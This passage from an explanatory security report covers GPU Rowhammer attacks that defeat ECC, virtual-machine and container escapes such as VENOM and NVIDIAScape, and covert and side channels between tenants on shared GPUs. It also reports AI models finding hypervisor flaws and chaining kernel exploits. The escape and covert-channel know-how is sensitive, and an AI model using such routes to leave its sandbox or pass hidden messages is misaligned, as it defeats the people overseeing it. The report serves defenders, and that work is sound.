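2. Shortly before the driver needs the next region, the attacker gives up the page that contains a weak cell. The driver puts page tables there.
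3. The attacker hammers the neighbouring rows until a bit flips in one of the entries, which then leads to a different page. If that page doesn't belong to the attacker, they rearrange their data and try again.
4. The attacker gives up the page that the altered entry leads to, and the driver fills it with page tables too. The attacker can now edit its own page tables and through them reach all of the GPU's memory.

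Only flips in certain positions are useful. The page number in an entry starts at bit 8, so a flip in bit 20 changes it by 2¹², or 4,096 pages. Each page is 4,096 bytes, so the entry now points to memory 16 MB away. The researchers found 34 flips in six banks, and nine of them moved the destination far enough to reach another region. Finding a usable flip took about three hours on average, and the rest of the attack took less than 20 seconds.

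The researchers then read other programs' memory on the GPU. One victim program used an NVIDIA encryption library that kept a secret key in GPU memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds at a time. They recovered the complete key in 44 of 1,000 runs. They report that they also read the weights of a large language model, which are an easier target because they stay in memory for as long as the model runs.

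They also changed a program's code, removing one branch instruction from NVIDIA's standard library for matrix arithmetic. This reduced the accuracy of the same five image models to about 0.1%. Checking the weights for changes would not reveal the attack, because it doesn't alter them.

### Control of the host

A field in each GPU page table entry records whether the entry refers to the GPU's memory or the host's, so an attacker who can edit the entries can make the GPU access host memory. The IOMMU should limit the GPU to the parts of host memory that the driver has set aside for it.

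GPUBreach gained full control of the host with the IOMMU on. The GPU is allowed to write to a queue of messages for its driver, which runs with the host kernel's privileges. Each message includes a count of the blocks it occupies, and the driver copied that many blocks into a space with room for 16 without checking the count. The attacker forged a message with a count of 17. The extra block overwrote an address that the driver used later, which let the attacker write four bytes anywhere in kernel memory. Changing the record of which user owned the attacker's program then gave that program root (full administrator) privileges. The attack assumes that the attacker has already learned some kernel addresses through a side channel.

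The IOMMU worked as designed, since it restricts which memory a device can write to and does not inspect the data. The driver did not check those messages because only the GPU's own privileged components were supposed to write them. Checking them would have blocked this last step but left the GPU's memory exposed.

The experiment's setup matches a workstation, or a server where tenants' containers share one GPU and one kernel. If a cloud provider gives a virtual machine a whole GPU, the driver runs inside the guest, so the same attack would presumably take over that guest but not the provider's host. The attack also needs the feature that automatically moves pages between GPU and host memory, which NVIDIA disables when several virtual GPUs time-share one card. Lin and colleagues list MIG as untested.

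Two other groups attacked GPU page tables at about the same time, in GDDRHammer and GeForge. *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a news report that these attacks work only with the IOMMU off, which is the default on many machines. With the IOMMU off, the GPU can write directly to all of the host's memory, so the attacker doesn't need a flaw in the driver. GDDRHammer hammered the rows on both sides of its target and got far more bit flips than the others. GeForge found few flips on the A6000 but also worked on an RTX 3060, a cheaper gaming card, where the demonstration ended with the attacker running commands as root.

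### GPUThor: thousands of times more flips

All four attacks worked only with ECC off, because they flipped so few bits that two flips almost never fell close enough together to defeat it. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) produced flips that did, by activating the important rows more often than the decoys, as Blacksmith had done on ordinary processors.

This is harder on a GPU because the hardware merges requests to save time. If threads in the same group request one row several times, the memory controller activates it only once. GeForge describes an uneven pattern but reports hardly more flips than GPUHammer, and Lin and colleagues believe its requests were merged. They avoided merging by sending the repeated requests from different groups of threads, each for a different part of the row.

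The researchers also worked out when the chip's defence acts. They repeated a known flip with patterns of different lengths, and it recurred reliably only when the length divided evenly into 72 refresh steps. The defence therefore probably acts once every 72 steps, whereas earlier attacks were designed as if it acted at every step. This meant they could spend five of every six steps on the important rows and use the sixth only for decoys. A row near the target got about 110,000 activations in each refresh period, compared with 16,000 in GPUHammer.

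| Attack | Flips per GB on an A6000 | ECC | IOMMU | Most serious result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 | off | not relevant | ruined model accuracy |
| GeForge | 18 | off | off | root on the host |
| GPUBreach | 45 | off | on | root on the host |
| GDDRHammer | 758 | off | off | root on the host |
| GPUThor | 114,488 | off for the count, on for the attack | on or off, depending on the type of error | root on the host |

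The researchers tested three other workstation cards of the same generation, all rented from a cloud provider. The A4000 had about 73,000 bit flips per gigabyte, the A4500 about 75,000 and the A5000 about 378,000. These per-gigabyte figures are projections, as is the A6000's, because the researchers hammered only four banks on each card, which hold half a gigabyte on the A6000 and a quarter of a gigabyte on the others. With ECC off, the page table attack on the A6000 now took about a minute from start to finish, down from almost 22 hours with GPUHammer's pattern.

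### Why two or three flips defeat ECC

ECC stores a few check bits alongside each word of data and calculates them from the data. Only some combinations of data and check bits are valid, and the usual code ensures that any two valid combinations differ in at least four bits. What the hardware can do depends on how many bits have flipped:

- After one flip, the stored word is one bit away from the original and at least three away from every other valid word. The hardware changes it back.
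- After two flips, the word is two bits away from the original and may be just as close to another valid word. The hardware can tell that something is wrong but not how to repair it.
- After three flips, the word may be only one bit away from a different valid word. The hardware then "repairs" it by changing a fourth bit and reports a successful correction.

NVIDIA doesn't publish the A6000's error-correcting code. Lin and colleagues infer from the errors they caused that it uses 8 check bits for every 16 bytes of data. A textbook code with the properties they describe needs 9, so the actual code must differ in some detail from their description.

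With ECC off, they counted 387 words of 16 bytes with two flips and 2 with three, across all four cards. The A5000 had 306 of the double flips and both of the triple ones. The large number follows from simple probability. If n flips land at random among m words, about

n² / 2m

words receive two of them. The A5000 had 94,389 flips in a quarter of a gigabyte, or about 16.8 million words, and the formula gives 266 double flips. For GPUHammer's eight flips in half a gigabyte, the expected number is about one in a million. ECC was thus a good defence against the earlier attacks, but its protection weakens with the square of the number of flips. A pattern that produces ten times as many flips produces about a hundred times as many uncorrectable words.

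### Root with ECC on

The cloud provider didn't let customers turn on ECC, so the researchers tested ECC only on their own A6000. They caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but couldn't repair, and one that it repaired incorrectly.

After a detected error, the card stops every GPU kernel and must be reset before anyone can use it again. This is supposed to make the error safe, but it lets one tenant shut down the others. The researchers could cause about one such error an hour. If each recovery takes 20 minutes, as it can in a cloud, the card is unavailable for almost a quarter of the time.

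The card also takes about 10 milliseconds to stop after the error, and until then the attacker's GPU kernel keeps running and can use the corrupted page table. The kernel can't request new memory in that time, so the attacker must predict where the altered entry will point and put a second page table there beforehand. With the IOMMU off, the attacker can become root on the host in less than a millisecond and remains root after the card stops. Of the 94 errors, 26 were in positions that allow this.

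The error that the hardware wrongly repaired was more useful to the attacker. The card recorded a successful correction and kept running, so the attacker had all the time needed to gain root using the GPUBreach method with the IOMMU on. But this result depends on a single triple flip in four banks. It proves that the attack is possible but doesn't establish that an attacker could count on finding such a flip on another card.

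Preparation took about four days, because the attacker has to find the weak bits one at a time without setting off a detected error. ECC corrects single flips, but the attacker can still notice them by timing its own program. When the hardware corrects an error, the card reports it to the driver, and the GPU kernel that was running finishes in 7.6 milliseconds instead of 4.5. The final attack then takes less than two minutes.

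The researchers ran this attack on a machine with no other users. The hospital's neighbour would have to control the layout of GPU memory while other programs used it, which is presumably harder.

### NVIDIA's advice and other remedies

The researchers reported GPUThor to NVIDIA on 29 April 2026, and NVIDIA asked them to keep it secret until 25 August, when the company planned to publish a notice. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* dates the notice to 21 August. The article also says the attack gained root access on all four cards with ECC enabled, but the paper demonstrates this only for the A6000.

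OSG, which coordinates shared computing for researchers, summarised NVIDIA's notice for its members (OSG, 2026). NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but now together with the IOMMU. It also advises operators to watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review how tenants share GPUs, and use data-centre products where security matters most. A driver update alone doesn't fully solve the problem.

According to OSG, NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the route to the host. This is true of the attack that uses double flips, which reached the host only with the IOMMU off. The attack with the triple flip reached the host even with the IOMMU on. The IOMMU does not protect other tenants' data on the GPU itself from either attack.

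Monitoring can also miss errors, because the card's count of corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand and includes wrongly repaired words as successes. Operators should still notice errors that the card detects but cannot correct, since each one stops the card. Each memory bank has eight spare rows to replace faulty ones, and repeated errors use them up. On the A6000 this took 18 hours, after which the card qualified for replacement under NVIDIA's returns policy, so a dishonest owner could hammer an old card to get a new one.

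The driver could prevent the page table attacks more directly by keeping page tables in a part of memory that isn't next to any user's data. Researchers have proposed similar separation for virtual machines, with each tenant's data in its own group of rows. This makes memory management more complicated and less flexible, but unlike ECC, it doesn't depend on how many bits an attacker can flip. A tenant could still corrupt its own data, but that wouldn't harm anyone else.

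### What about data-centre AI chips?

The results don't apply to all GDDR6 cards. GPUThor produced no bit flips on three data-centre cards (an A10, an L4 and an L40) or on the newer generation of workstation cards. The researchers suspect that these cards have a different form of target row refresh, though they may not be vulnerable at all.

The Toronto papers found no bit flips in the HBM they tested. GPUHammer tested four banks of an A100, and GPUThor tested a gigabyte of an A30, a smaller card with an older version of HBM. Neither paper tested the newer versions in NVIDIA's larger AI chips, such as the H100 and B100.

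HBM isn't immune to Rowhammer. Lin and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which researchers controlled HBM2 chips directly, without a GPU, and saw bit flips after about 20,000 activations. GPUThor achieved more than five times as many activations per row on the A6000. If an A30 allows a similar rate, something other than a low activation count probably protected it. The memory chip's own defence may have refreshed the right rows in time. Its built-in error correction may also have repaired single flips before anyone could see them, as Lin and colleagues suggest for the A100. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell cards turn this correction on automatically where they have it.

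Data-centre chips from the A100 on can also confine a detected memory error to the program that caused it, so one tenant can't so easily shut down the rest. Under MIG, two tenants' data never share a bank. The GPUHammer paper argues that this prevents one tenant from flipping another's bits, although the Toronto group didn't test it. NVIDIA's first notice, as quoted by The Hacker News (2025), says that the risk depends on the memory device, the platform and the settings. According to the GPUBreach paper, the notice suggests that several GPU generations may be affected, including Hopper and Blackwell.

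The A100 result is weak evidence of safety because it comes from the 2025 hammering pattern. That pattern produced eight flips in four banks of an A6000. A year later, the same group used a better pattern and found 57,247 flips in four banks of the same model.

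## How does a program break out of a virtual machine?

GPUBreach took over the host by exploiting a count that NVIDIA's driver did not check. Hypervisors contain similar mistakes in the code that handles input from guests, and a hostile guest can use them to escape without flipping any bits.

### What a guest can reach

Most of the time, a guest's instructions run directly on the processor, without the hypervisor. When the guest needs the hypervisor for something, such as using an emulated disk, the processor pauses the guest and starts the hypervisor. This switch is called an exit. The hypervisor reads the guest's registers, and sometimes the instruction that caused the exit, to work out which operation the guest requested. It then performs the operation and lets the guest continue. A hostile guest can put any values in its registers before the exit.

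Many escapes come through emulated devices. An operating system is built to work with disks, a network card and a keyboard controller, so a program on the host, called the virtual machine monitor (or monitor), imitates them. QEMU, which VMScape attacked, is one example. Ordinary drivers send commands to a device in a sensible order, but a hostile guest can send them in any order, and the monitor has to handle them all safely.

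Guests can also make hypercalls, which are direct requests to the hypervisor, much like the system calls a program makes to its kernel. A guest might use one to change a page table or share a page with another guest.

Because exits are slow, many cloud guests use devices designed for virtual machines. Under virtio, a common standard for these devices, the guest and the monitor share a queue in the guest's memory. The guest lists the addresses and lengths of the data it wants to send, and the monitor can handle many requests after a single exit. But the guest can change the queue at any time. If the monitor checks a length and then reads it again when copying the data, the guest can increase the length after the check. To prevent this, the monitor has to read the length into its own memory once, then check and use only that copy.

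Operators can close some of these routes but not all, since a guest that can't reach a disk or a network would be useless to its tenant.

### VENOM and the floppy controller

In *VENOM*, Geffner (2015), of the security company CrowdStrike, announced a flaw in QEMU's virtual floppy disk controller that might let code inside a guest run programs on the host. The public catalogue of software flaws lists VENOM as CVE-2015-3456.

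CrowdStrike's *VENOM Vulnerability Details* explains the error. The guest sends the controller one byte at a time. QEMU stores each byte in a 512-byte buffer and advances a counter. The first byte identifies the command, which determines how many parameter bytes follow. After the last parameter, QEMU carries out the command and resets the counter to zero. Commands are only a few bytes long, so the counter should never get near 512. QEMU didn't check that it stayed below 512.

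For 30 of the 32 commands, QEMU resets the counter at once. The two exceptions let the guest keep writing:

- "Read ID" has a built-in delay, and QEMU resets the counter only after 20 milliseconds. Until then, QEMU stores every further byte in the next position. The guest needs about 510 more bytes to fill the buffer, which leaves 39 microseconds for each.
- "Drive specification" resets the counter in either of two cases. One depends on the last parameter, which the guest chooses. The other requires a command of more than seven bytes, but this command always has six. A guest that chooses the parameter accordingly can avoid both cases, and then it has as long as it likes.

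Once the buffer is full, each further byte overwrites whatever QEMU keeps next in memory, which is called a buffer overflow. If the attacker can overwrite the address of a function that QEMU will call later, they can choose what QEMU runs next. QEMU is a program on the host, so the attacker's code then runs outside the virtual machine. CrowdStrike's account explains the overflow but doesn't include a complete escape.

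The flaw was in QEMU's floppy controller, so it mattered even though hardly any cloud customer in 2015 used a floppy drive. QEMU's standard imitation of a PC included the controller, as real PCs once did, and a guest could send it commands with no drive attached. Red Hat, which sells a version of Linux, warned that QEMU set up the controller for every guest with an ordinary PC processor and that administrators couldn't remove it. Removing the controller from the hospital's virtual machine wouldn't have protected the hospital anyway, because the neighbour would attack through the controller in its own virtual machine.

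The Xen hypervisor also uses QEMU's device code. VENOM therefore affected everyone who ran QEMU or Xen, including customers of cloud hosts, according to Rapid7's *How Poisonous is VENOM (CVE-2015-3456) to your Virtual Environments?* (2015). Infosec Institute's *VENOM Vulnerability Opens Millions of Virtual Machines to Attack* traces the flaw to 2004, when developers first added the floppy controller to QEMU.

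### A shortcut in Xen

A hypervisor can also fail without an overflow. This happened to Xen in its older mode, which has no second layer of page tables. The guest's own tables contain real physical addresses, so Xen can't let the guest write to them directly. The guest must make a hypercall for each change, and Xen checks that the new entry points only to memory the guest may use and never gives the guest write access to a page table.

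Page tables have several levels. An entry at the second level normally leads to a first-level table, which has 512 entries for pages of 4,096 bytes each. But if one particular bit in the second-level entry is set, the processor skips the first-level table and treats the entry as one large page of

512 × 4,096 bytes = 2 MB

To save time, Xen skipped its full check when an update changed only certain settings in an entry and not its address. In October 2015, the Xen project disclosed in security advisory XSA-148 that guests could exploit this shortcut to create large pages that Xen should have refused. A guest could create a permitted entry that pointed to one of its first-level tables, then set the entry's large-page and write bits. If the table was at the start of a 2 MB block, the guest could write to the whole block, including the table itself. It could then edit the table to give itself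 access to all of the machine's memory.

Every version of Xen since 3.4, released in 2009, had the flaw. VENOM involved writing outside a buffer, an error that automatic tools can often detect while a program runs. In Xen, every write went to a valid address, but the rule for deciding which updates needed checking was wrong. Tools that look for memory errors are presumably much less likely to notice a mistake of this kind.

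### An escape at Pwn2Own

At the Pwn2Own contests, researchers attack current products for prize money, and the organiser passes the flaws on to the manufacturers. STAR Labs' *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* reports that its researcher Nguyễn Hoàng Thạch used a memory corruption flaw to exploit VMware ESXi, a hypervisor common in company data centres. He also completed an optional cross-tenant code execution task, which presumably meant running code in another customer's virtual machine.

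The attack earned $200,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin* (2026). *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports a total of $1,298,250 for 47 previously unknown flaws, so this attack earned about 15% of the prize money. The organiser evidently considers such escapes difficult or valuable. They also happen outside contests, as when attackers exploited other VMware flaws in 2025.

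Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) VMware ESXi VMXNET3 espQueueMask Out-Of-Bounds Write Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2026) describes an ESXi flaw from Pwn2Own, possibly the same one. ESXi's virtual network card didn't properly check a value from the guest and could write past the end of an array. An attacker with full control of a guest, which any tenant has over its own, could use this to run code with the hypervisor's privileges. The error resembles VENOM, but an operator can't just remove the device, because guests need a network card.

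### Containers and GPU software

Programs in containers call the host's kernel directly, and Linux offers them several hundred kinds of request. A flaw in the code that handles any of them may let an attacker take over the host. Edera's *Minimal Is No Longer Enough* points out that the same flaw in a virtual machine gives the attacker only the guest's kernel. The attacker still has to defeat the hypervisor to reach the host. Edera sells an alternative to containers, but this comparison is uncontroversial. Containers remain popular because they start quickly and don't need a second operating system.

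Containers are a common way to package AI software. To use a GPU, a container needs the host to connect it to the GPU's driver. NVIDIA's Container Toolkit does this for NVIDIA GPUs, and the security company Wiz, owned by Google, has found several ways to escape from a container by exploiting the toolkit.

In 2024 Wiz disclosed CVE-2024-0132, a flaw in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit that left a gap between checking a file and using it. When the toolkit prepared a container, a malicious container image could replace a file with a link after the check, which caused the toolkit to make the host's file system visible inside the container. The attacker could then reach the host service that starts containers and have it start one with full privileges. NVIDIA's first fix, in September 2024, was incomplete, and the company released another in February 2025.

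Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* describes a simpler flaw, CVE-2025-23266. While starting a container, the toolkit runs a small setup program on the host with administrator privileges. This program inherited environment variables (named settings) from the container's image. One standard Linux variable makes a program load an extra library before it starts. The image's author could set this variable to a library inside the image, and the setup program would load and run that library on the host. Wiz built such an image with a three-line file.

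The flaw has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10, according to The Hacker News. One customer could have become root on the host and read or changed every other customer's data and models on a service that lets customers run their own containers on shared GPUs. MIG wouldn't have prevented this, because the attacker's code ran on the main processor and could read the other customers' data before it reached the GPU. Wiz reported the flaw through Pwn2Own on 17 May 2025, and NVIDIA published its notice on 15 July.

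Wiz says it had used similar escapes to reach sensitive customer data at Replicate, which runs AI models for its customers, and at DigitalOcean. It concludes that providers shouldn't rely on containers alone and should add a stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine.

Virtual machines that share a GPU usually depend on another NVIDIA component, the manager that gives each guest its vGPU. Like a monitor, it runs on the host and handles requests from guests that don't trust each other. In January 2025 NVIDIA announced a flaw that could let a malicious guest corrupt the manager's memory, and in July 2025 it announced another that could let a guest overflow one of the manager's buffers. According to NVIDIA, either flaw might let an attacker run code, among other effects. NVIDIA gave the type of each error but few other details, so outsiders can't easily judge how difficult an escape would be.

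A vGPU with its own MIG instance still depends on this manager, so dividing the hardware doesn't protect tenants from a flaw in the manager. With pass-through, the host doesn't need the manager, so the hospital would avoid this risk but pay for a whole GPU.

### Smaller and safer monitors

Operators can reduce the risk most simply by giving guests fewer devices. Without a floppy controller, a guest could not have used VENOM.

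Amazon's engineers followed this approach in Firecracker, an open-source monitor for running many small virtual machines. When they described it in 2020, it imitated only a few devices, such as a disk, a network card and a serial port, while QEMU could imitate more than 40. They counted about 50,000 lines of code in Firecracker and more than 1.4 million in QEMU.

Both monitors also rely on KVM, which has about 120,000 lines. Including it brings the totals to roughly 170,000 and 1.52 million and lowers the reduction to 89%. Both also depend on the rest of the host's kernel, which these totals leave out. But much of QEMU's code supports devices and processors that a particular cloud server doesn't use, so the line counts overstate how much more code a guest can attack in QEMU.

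Firecracker's developers also wrote it in Rust, a memory-safe language. Rust programs normally check every array position before using it. If VENOM's buffer had been in such a program, the first write past the end would have stopped the monitor, and the neighbour would have crashed its own virtual machine instead of escaping it. But to work with hardware and guest memory, a monitor needs some operations that Rust can't check, which programmers mark as "unsafe". Rust also doesn't prevent mistakes in a hypervisor's rules, so a hypervisor written in Rust could still have included Xen's shortcut.

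AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026) describes an overflow in Firecracker. A guest with root privileges could change the settings of a virtio queue after the device had started, which could make Firecracker write outside the intended memory. This could crash Firecracker or possibly let the guest run code on the host, though running code required further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel. The flaw was in an optional, faster way of connecting devices. The default method and Amazon's own services were not vulnerable.

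Operators can also confine the monitor in case an attacker takes it over. Ubuntu's *VENOM* (2015) explains that the standard setup ran QEMU under a separate user account and used AppArmor, a Linux security feature, to restrict what QEMU could reach on the host. Firecracker comes with a similar sandbox, which in 2020 allowed it only 24 types of request to the kernel. An attacker who controls a sandboxed monitor still needs a second flaw, usually in the host's kernel, to reach other tenants. A sandbox doesn't help if the first flaw is in KVM or Xen, which already run with full privileges.

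| Flaw | Fewer devices | Memory-safe language | Sandboxed monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| VENOM | prevents it | turns it into a crash | limits the damage |
| Xen's page table shortcut | no help | no help | no help |
| ESXi network card | impractical | probably turns it into a crash | probably little help |
| Firecracker's virtio queue | prevents it if the option is off | did not prevent it | limits the damage |

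Edera argues that Firecracker's developers can fix individual flaws but can't remove the virtio code, where attackers will keep looking for more. Edera is right about Firecracker. Edera's own design has no device emulation, but its guests must still exchange data with disks and networks, so some host code presumably has to handle what they send. Researchers have also tried to prove mathematically that a hypervisor enforces its rules, but this is practical only for small hypervisors.

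### AI systems that look for escapes

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview, one of its language models, had found a flaw in a memory-safe monitor in use. The flaw was in one of the monitor's unsafe operations and let a malicious guest write outside the intended part of the monitor's memory on the host. Anthropic didn't name the monitor because the flaw was still unpatched. The flaw may be the one in Firecracker that Anthropic also reported and Amazon published that month.

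According to Anthropic, a guest could easily use the flaw to disrupt the host, but the model failed to turn it into a working escape. The model did better against the Linux kernel, where it combined two, three or sometimes four flaws to gain root access in nearly a dozen cases. Such attacks threaten containers more directly than virtual machines. An attacker who has taken over a sandboxed monitor still needs a second flaw, and could use kernel flaws like these, although some presumably wouldn't work because the sandbox blocks many requests to the kernel.

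Anthropic has a commercial interest in these results, but Amazon confirmed and fixed the Firecracker flaw. Anthropic (2026) also reports that security firms it had engaged reviewed 6,376 findings from its models and judged 94.2% to be real flaws. The published findings also include a flaw in runc, a program that starts containers. A malicious container image could make runc write to the host's file system.

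The models have found flaws faster than developers have repaired them. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Few of these projects are hypervisors. Some of the reports may be wrong, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of them without outside review, and developers may have fixed some flaws without Anthropic's knowledge.

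### Full control, but repairable

L1TF Reloaded needed hours to steal a single key, but an attacker who escapes from a virtual machine and controls the host's kernel can normally read the hospital's memory at full speed, alter patient records or shut down the hospital's programs. Constant-time code and exclusive processor cores don't help, because the attacker can read the data directly instead of inferring it.

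A software flaw is usually easier to repair than a processor flaw. To fix VENOM, QEMU's developers only had to keep a counter inside the buffer, which caused no noticeable slowdown, while some repairs for processor flaws slow every program on the machine. CrowdStrike worked with software makers and cloud providers before announcing VENOM, so patches were available the same day. Besides installing the patch, a provider has to restart each guest's copy of QEMU or move the guest to an updated host, because a running copy keeps the old code.

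A flaw can be repaired only after someone finds it, and VENOM went unnoticed for about eleven years and the Xen shortcut for about six. For the hospital, an unknown escape is more dangerous than a known slow leak, because its provider can guard against the leak by giving tenants separate cores or removing their memory from the hypervisor's reach.

AI systems can help defenders find flaws sooner, but they can also make a published patch more dangerous to providers that are slow to install it. Attackers can use a patch to find the error it fixes, and Anthropic reports that its model also wrote working attacks for flaws that developers had already patched.

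## What can one tenant learn about another on a shared GPU or GPU server?

A tenant whose program can't break out of its virtual machine or container may still learn about other tenants through a GPU or server they share. Most known GPU leaks rely on timing and reveal facts about another tenant's program, such as which AI model it runs. An earlier leak exposed the text that a model generated.

### Data left in local memory

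Each compute unit of a GPU has a small, fast local memory that programs use for intermediate results. In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), Sorensen and Khlaaf reported that many GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination did not clear this memory after a GPU kernel finished. Another program could then run its own GPU kernel to read the data left there.

On an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, the attacker collected about 5.5 MB of leftover data each time, which came to about 181 MB while a language model with 7 billion parameters answered one query. The data included the inputs to the model's last layer, which turns them into words. The victim used an openly available model, so the attacker could look up that layer's weights, repeat the calculation and read the answer with few errors.

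The GPU's page tables didn't prevent this leak because they control access to the GPU's main memory, not the local memory inside a compute unit. Clearing local memory between programs stops the leak. Apple had fixed its newest processors by the time of the announcement, Qualcomm and Imagination released fixes, and AMD planned an optional setting. The researchers did not find the flaw on NVIDIA's GPUs, where attacks between tenants have mostly relied on timing.

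### Address translation under MIG

MIG, NVIDIA's feature for dividing one GPU among tenants, gives each instance its own multiprocessors, cache banks and memory. The GPU also keeps recent address translations in small caches called translation lookaside buffers (TLBs), because looking them up in its page tables is slow. NVIDIA's documents did not list the TLBs among the parts that MIG divides.

Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, worked out how these TLBs are built. They let the GPU cache a translation, then changed the page table entry in memory without clearing the TLB. If the GPU later used the new translation, the old one had been evicted from the TLB. By varying what the program accessed in between, they determined the size and layout of each TLB. They found that on NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, all MIG instances share the last-level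 TLB.

A sender in one instance can therefore evict a receiver's translations in another, which slows the receiver's next accesses by a measurable amount. Zhang and colleagues tested this covert channel on Puzl Cloud, a commercial service that rented out MIG instances. It carried up to 31,000 bits a second with about 99.8% accuracy, and more than 25,000 while the victim was training a neural network. At the top rate, sending a gigabyte would take about three days.

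The evidence for a side channel was weaker. In a preliminary test, the researchers could tell with 100% accuracy which of six machine-learning frameworks another instance was using. But the upper-level TLBs, which the instances don't share, cover so much memory that ordinary programs seldom use the shared last level. According to a later paper on MIG, an attacker can use this leak to identify a model only while the victim is loading it.

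The researchers reported the flaw to NVIDIA in October 2022 and had heard nothing further when they published. NVIDIA has since said that its next generation, Hopper, mitigates the TLB side channel.

### Memory barriers that cross the partitions

Hopper has a different leak between MIG instances, which Gu, Levine and colleagues demonstrated on an H100 in *Behind Bars*. They first confirmed that MIG separates the data stored in the level-2 cache as NVIDIA says it does. A program in one instance can't evict another instance's data, so Prime+Probe, which depends on such evictions, doesn't work on that cache.

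They then ran a GPU kernel that did nothing but count, and measured its cache requests with NVIDIA's profiler. The kernel should have made almost none, but when a program in another instance kept starting GPU kernels, the profiler recorded tens of thousands, nearly all of them memory barriers. A memory barrier is an instruction that makes a thread finish its earlier reads and writes before it begins later ones. The counting kernel contained no barriers, so they had to come from the other instance.

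A cloud operator would normally keep customers away from the profiler, so the researchers looked for a way to detect the barriers by timing. The resulting attack works as follows:

1. The victim's program starts a GPU kernel. As part of this, the driver apparently makes the GPU issue memory barriers.
2. The barriers take effect in the cache partitions of all instances, including the attacker's.
3. The attacker's program runs thousands of threads that read their own data with a special load instruction, which seems to enforce a stricter order than ordinary loads. While barriers are arriving, these loads take about 0.7% longer.
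4. The attacker records the delays over time and obtains a record of when the victim was starting GPU kernels.

Ordinary loads also slow down on average with barriers, but their times vary so much that single measurements with and without barriers overlap. With the special loads, the two groups are clearly separate. NVIDIA hasn't published what the special load instruction does, and the researchers found it by reading the machine code of NVIDIA's own libraries.

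Used as a covert channel, this had a capacity of at most 1.57 kilobits a second after accounting for errors. When two other programs were also starting GPU kernels, the capacity fell to between 0.77 and 0.93 kilobits a second, depending on how often they did so. At those rates, a 256-bit key would still take less than half a second to send.

### From GPU kernels to language models

Language models constantly start GPU kernels, each of which performs a step such as a matrix multiplication. GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model, started about 19,000 kernels to answer one prompt. The time between steps depends on the model's design, so different models produce different patterns of delay.

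Gu and colleagues recorded 300 three-second traces for each of 20 open models, using varied prompts, and trained a classifier on them. The classifier identified the model with an F1 score of 94%, which combines the share of its identifications that were correct with the share of cases it found. Guessing would be right about 5% of the time.

The attacker can also estimate the length of a language model's answer. The model first processes the whole prompt in one pass, called prefill, and then generates its answer one token (about three quarters of an English word) at a time. Prefill uses longer GPU kernels and so produces fewer barriers a second, which lets the attacker see when it ends and how long generation lasts. For GPT-Neo answers of 30 to 100 tokens, the researchers determined the exact number of tokens with 97.4% accuracy. They could also estimate prompt length from the prefill time,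 but this is very difficult for models such as Llama-3.2 1B, whose prefill is extremely short.

These length measurements work only if the victim processes one prompt at a time. Busy services combine several prompts into a batch, so the attacker may see when each answer ends but can't reliably tell which prompt it belongs to. Gu and colleagues argue that customers who rent part of a GPU tend to have too little traffic to need batches. That is plausible for a hospital with a single internal assistant but less so for a busy public chatbot.

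The attack on models works on the H100 and H200, but not on the older A100 and A30. Barriers also cross between instances on the older chips, so the covert channel exists there too, but starting a GPU kernel on them doesn't issue any barriers. The researchers got the same results with driver versions from August 2024 to July 2025. They reported the leak to NVIDIA on 30 June 2025, and NVIDIA asked them to keep it secret until October.

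The victim can hide its pattern by issuing barriers at random, but they considerably slow memory accesses inside the instance that issues them. The victim could issue them from a second instance instead, but would have to rent it. Combining many short GPU kernels into a few long ones would also help, but takes a lot of engineering, especially where the code relies on NVIDIA's closed libraries.

### Page-migration counters on Grace Hopper

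The GH200 joins an ordinary processor to a Hopper GPU and lets the GPU read the processor's memory directly. To speed up these reads, the hardware counts how often the GPU reads each region of that memory. When a count reaches 256, the driver moves a 64 KB page from the region into the GPU's own memory. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that the GPU has only 256 of these counters, arranged in eight sets of 32, and that all MIG instances share them.

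The counters behave much like a cache. Each one covers a region of 2 MB, and if a program reads from too many regions that belong to one set, the hardware reassigns an older region's counter and that region's count is lost. In the covert channel, the receiver reads a page almost 256 times and then pauses. The sender reads enough other regions to evict the receiver's counter if it wants to send a 1, and does nothing if it wants to send a 0. The receiver then makes the last few reads and checks whether the page moves to the GPU, which makes reading it much faster, or stays where it is, which means the bit was a 1.

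This channel sent 8,500 bits a second with 1.5% errors, for a capacity of about 7,500 bits a second. Using two sets at once raised the raw rate to 15,500 bits a second with about 5% errors, for a capacity of about 11,000. Neither program can see the physical addresses that determine the set. The researchers avoided this problem by using 512 MB pages, each containing regions for all 256 counters.

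A second leak comes from the driver. All tenants' requests to move pages go through the same driver code, so one tenant's activity delays another's. The attacker kept causing its own pages to move and recorded the delays while the victim worked. This side channel was more informative than the counters. The delays also worked as a covert channel, but in only about half of the runs.

With this method, Nazaraliyev and colleagues identified which of 20 language models the victim was running with a score of about 94%, as high as with the attack that used memory barriers. They also estimated how many tokens Google's Gemma 3 1B processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. However, they used only 20 prompts for this estimate and assumed that the model processed one prompt at a time.

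The researchers could also identify which of 25 benchmark programs another tenant was running on the CPU, with up to 89% accuracy, even though that tenant wasn't using the GPU. Their explanation is that moving a page requires a lock on the program's memory map, which other memory operations also take. But they describe the lock as causing delays between threads of one program, which doesn't fully explain how a separate tenant's program could cause them.

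Classifiers score high in such tests partly because the attacker trained them on the machine it later attacked. When the researchers trained the classifier on a GH200 at one provider and tested it at another, with different driver versions, it was right 72% of the time, still far above the 5% expected from guessing. A real attacker would also encounter models outside the 20, which a classifier of this kind would always misidentify.

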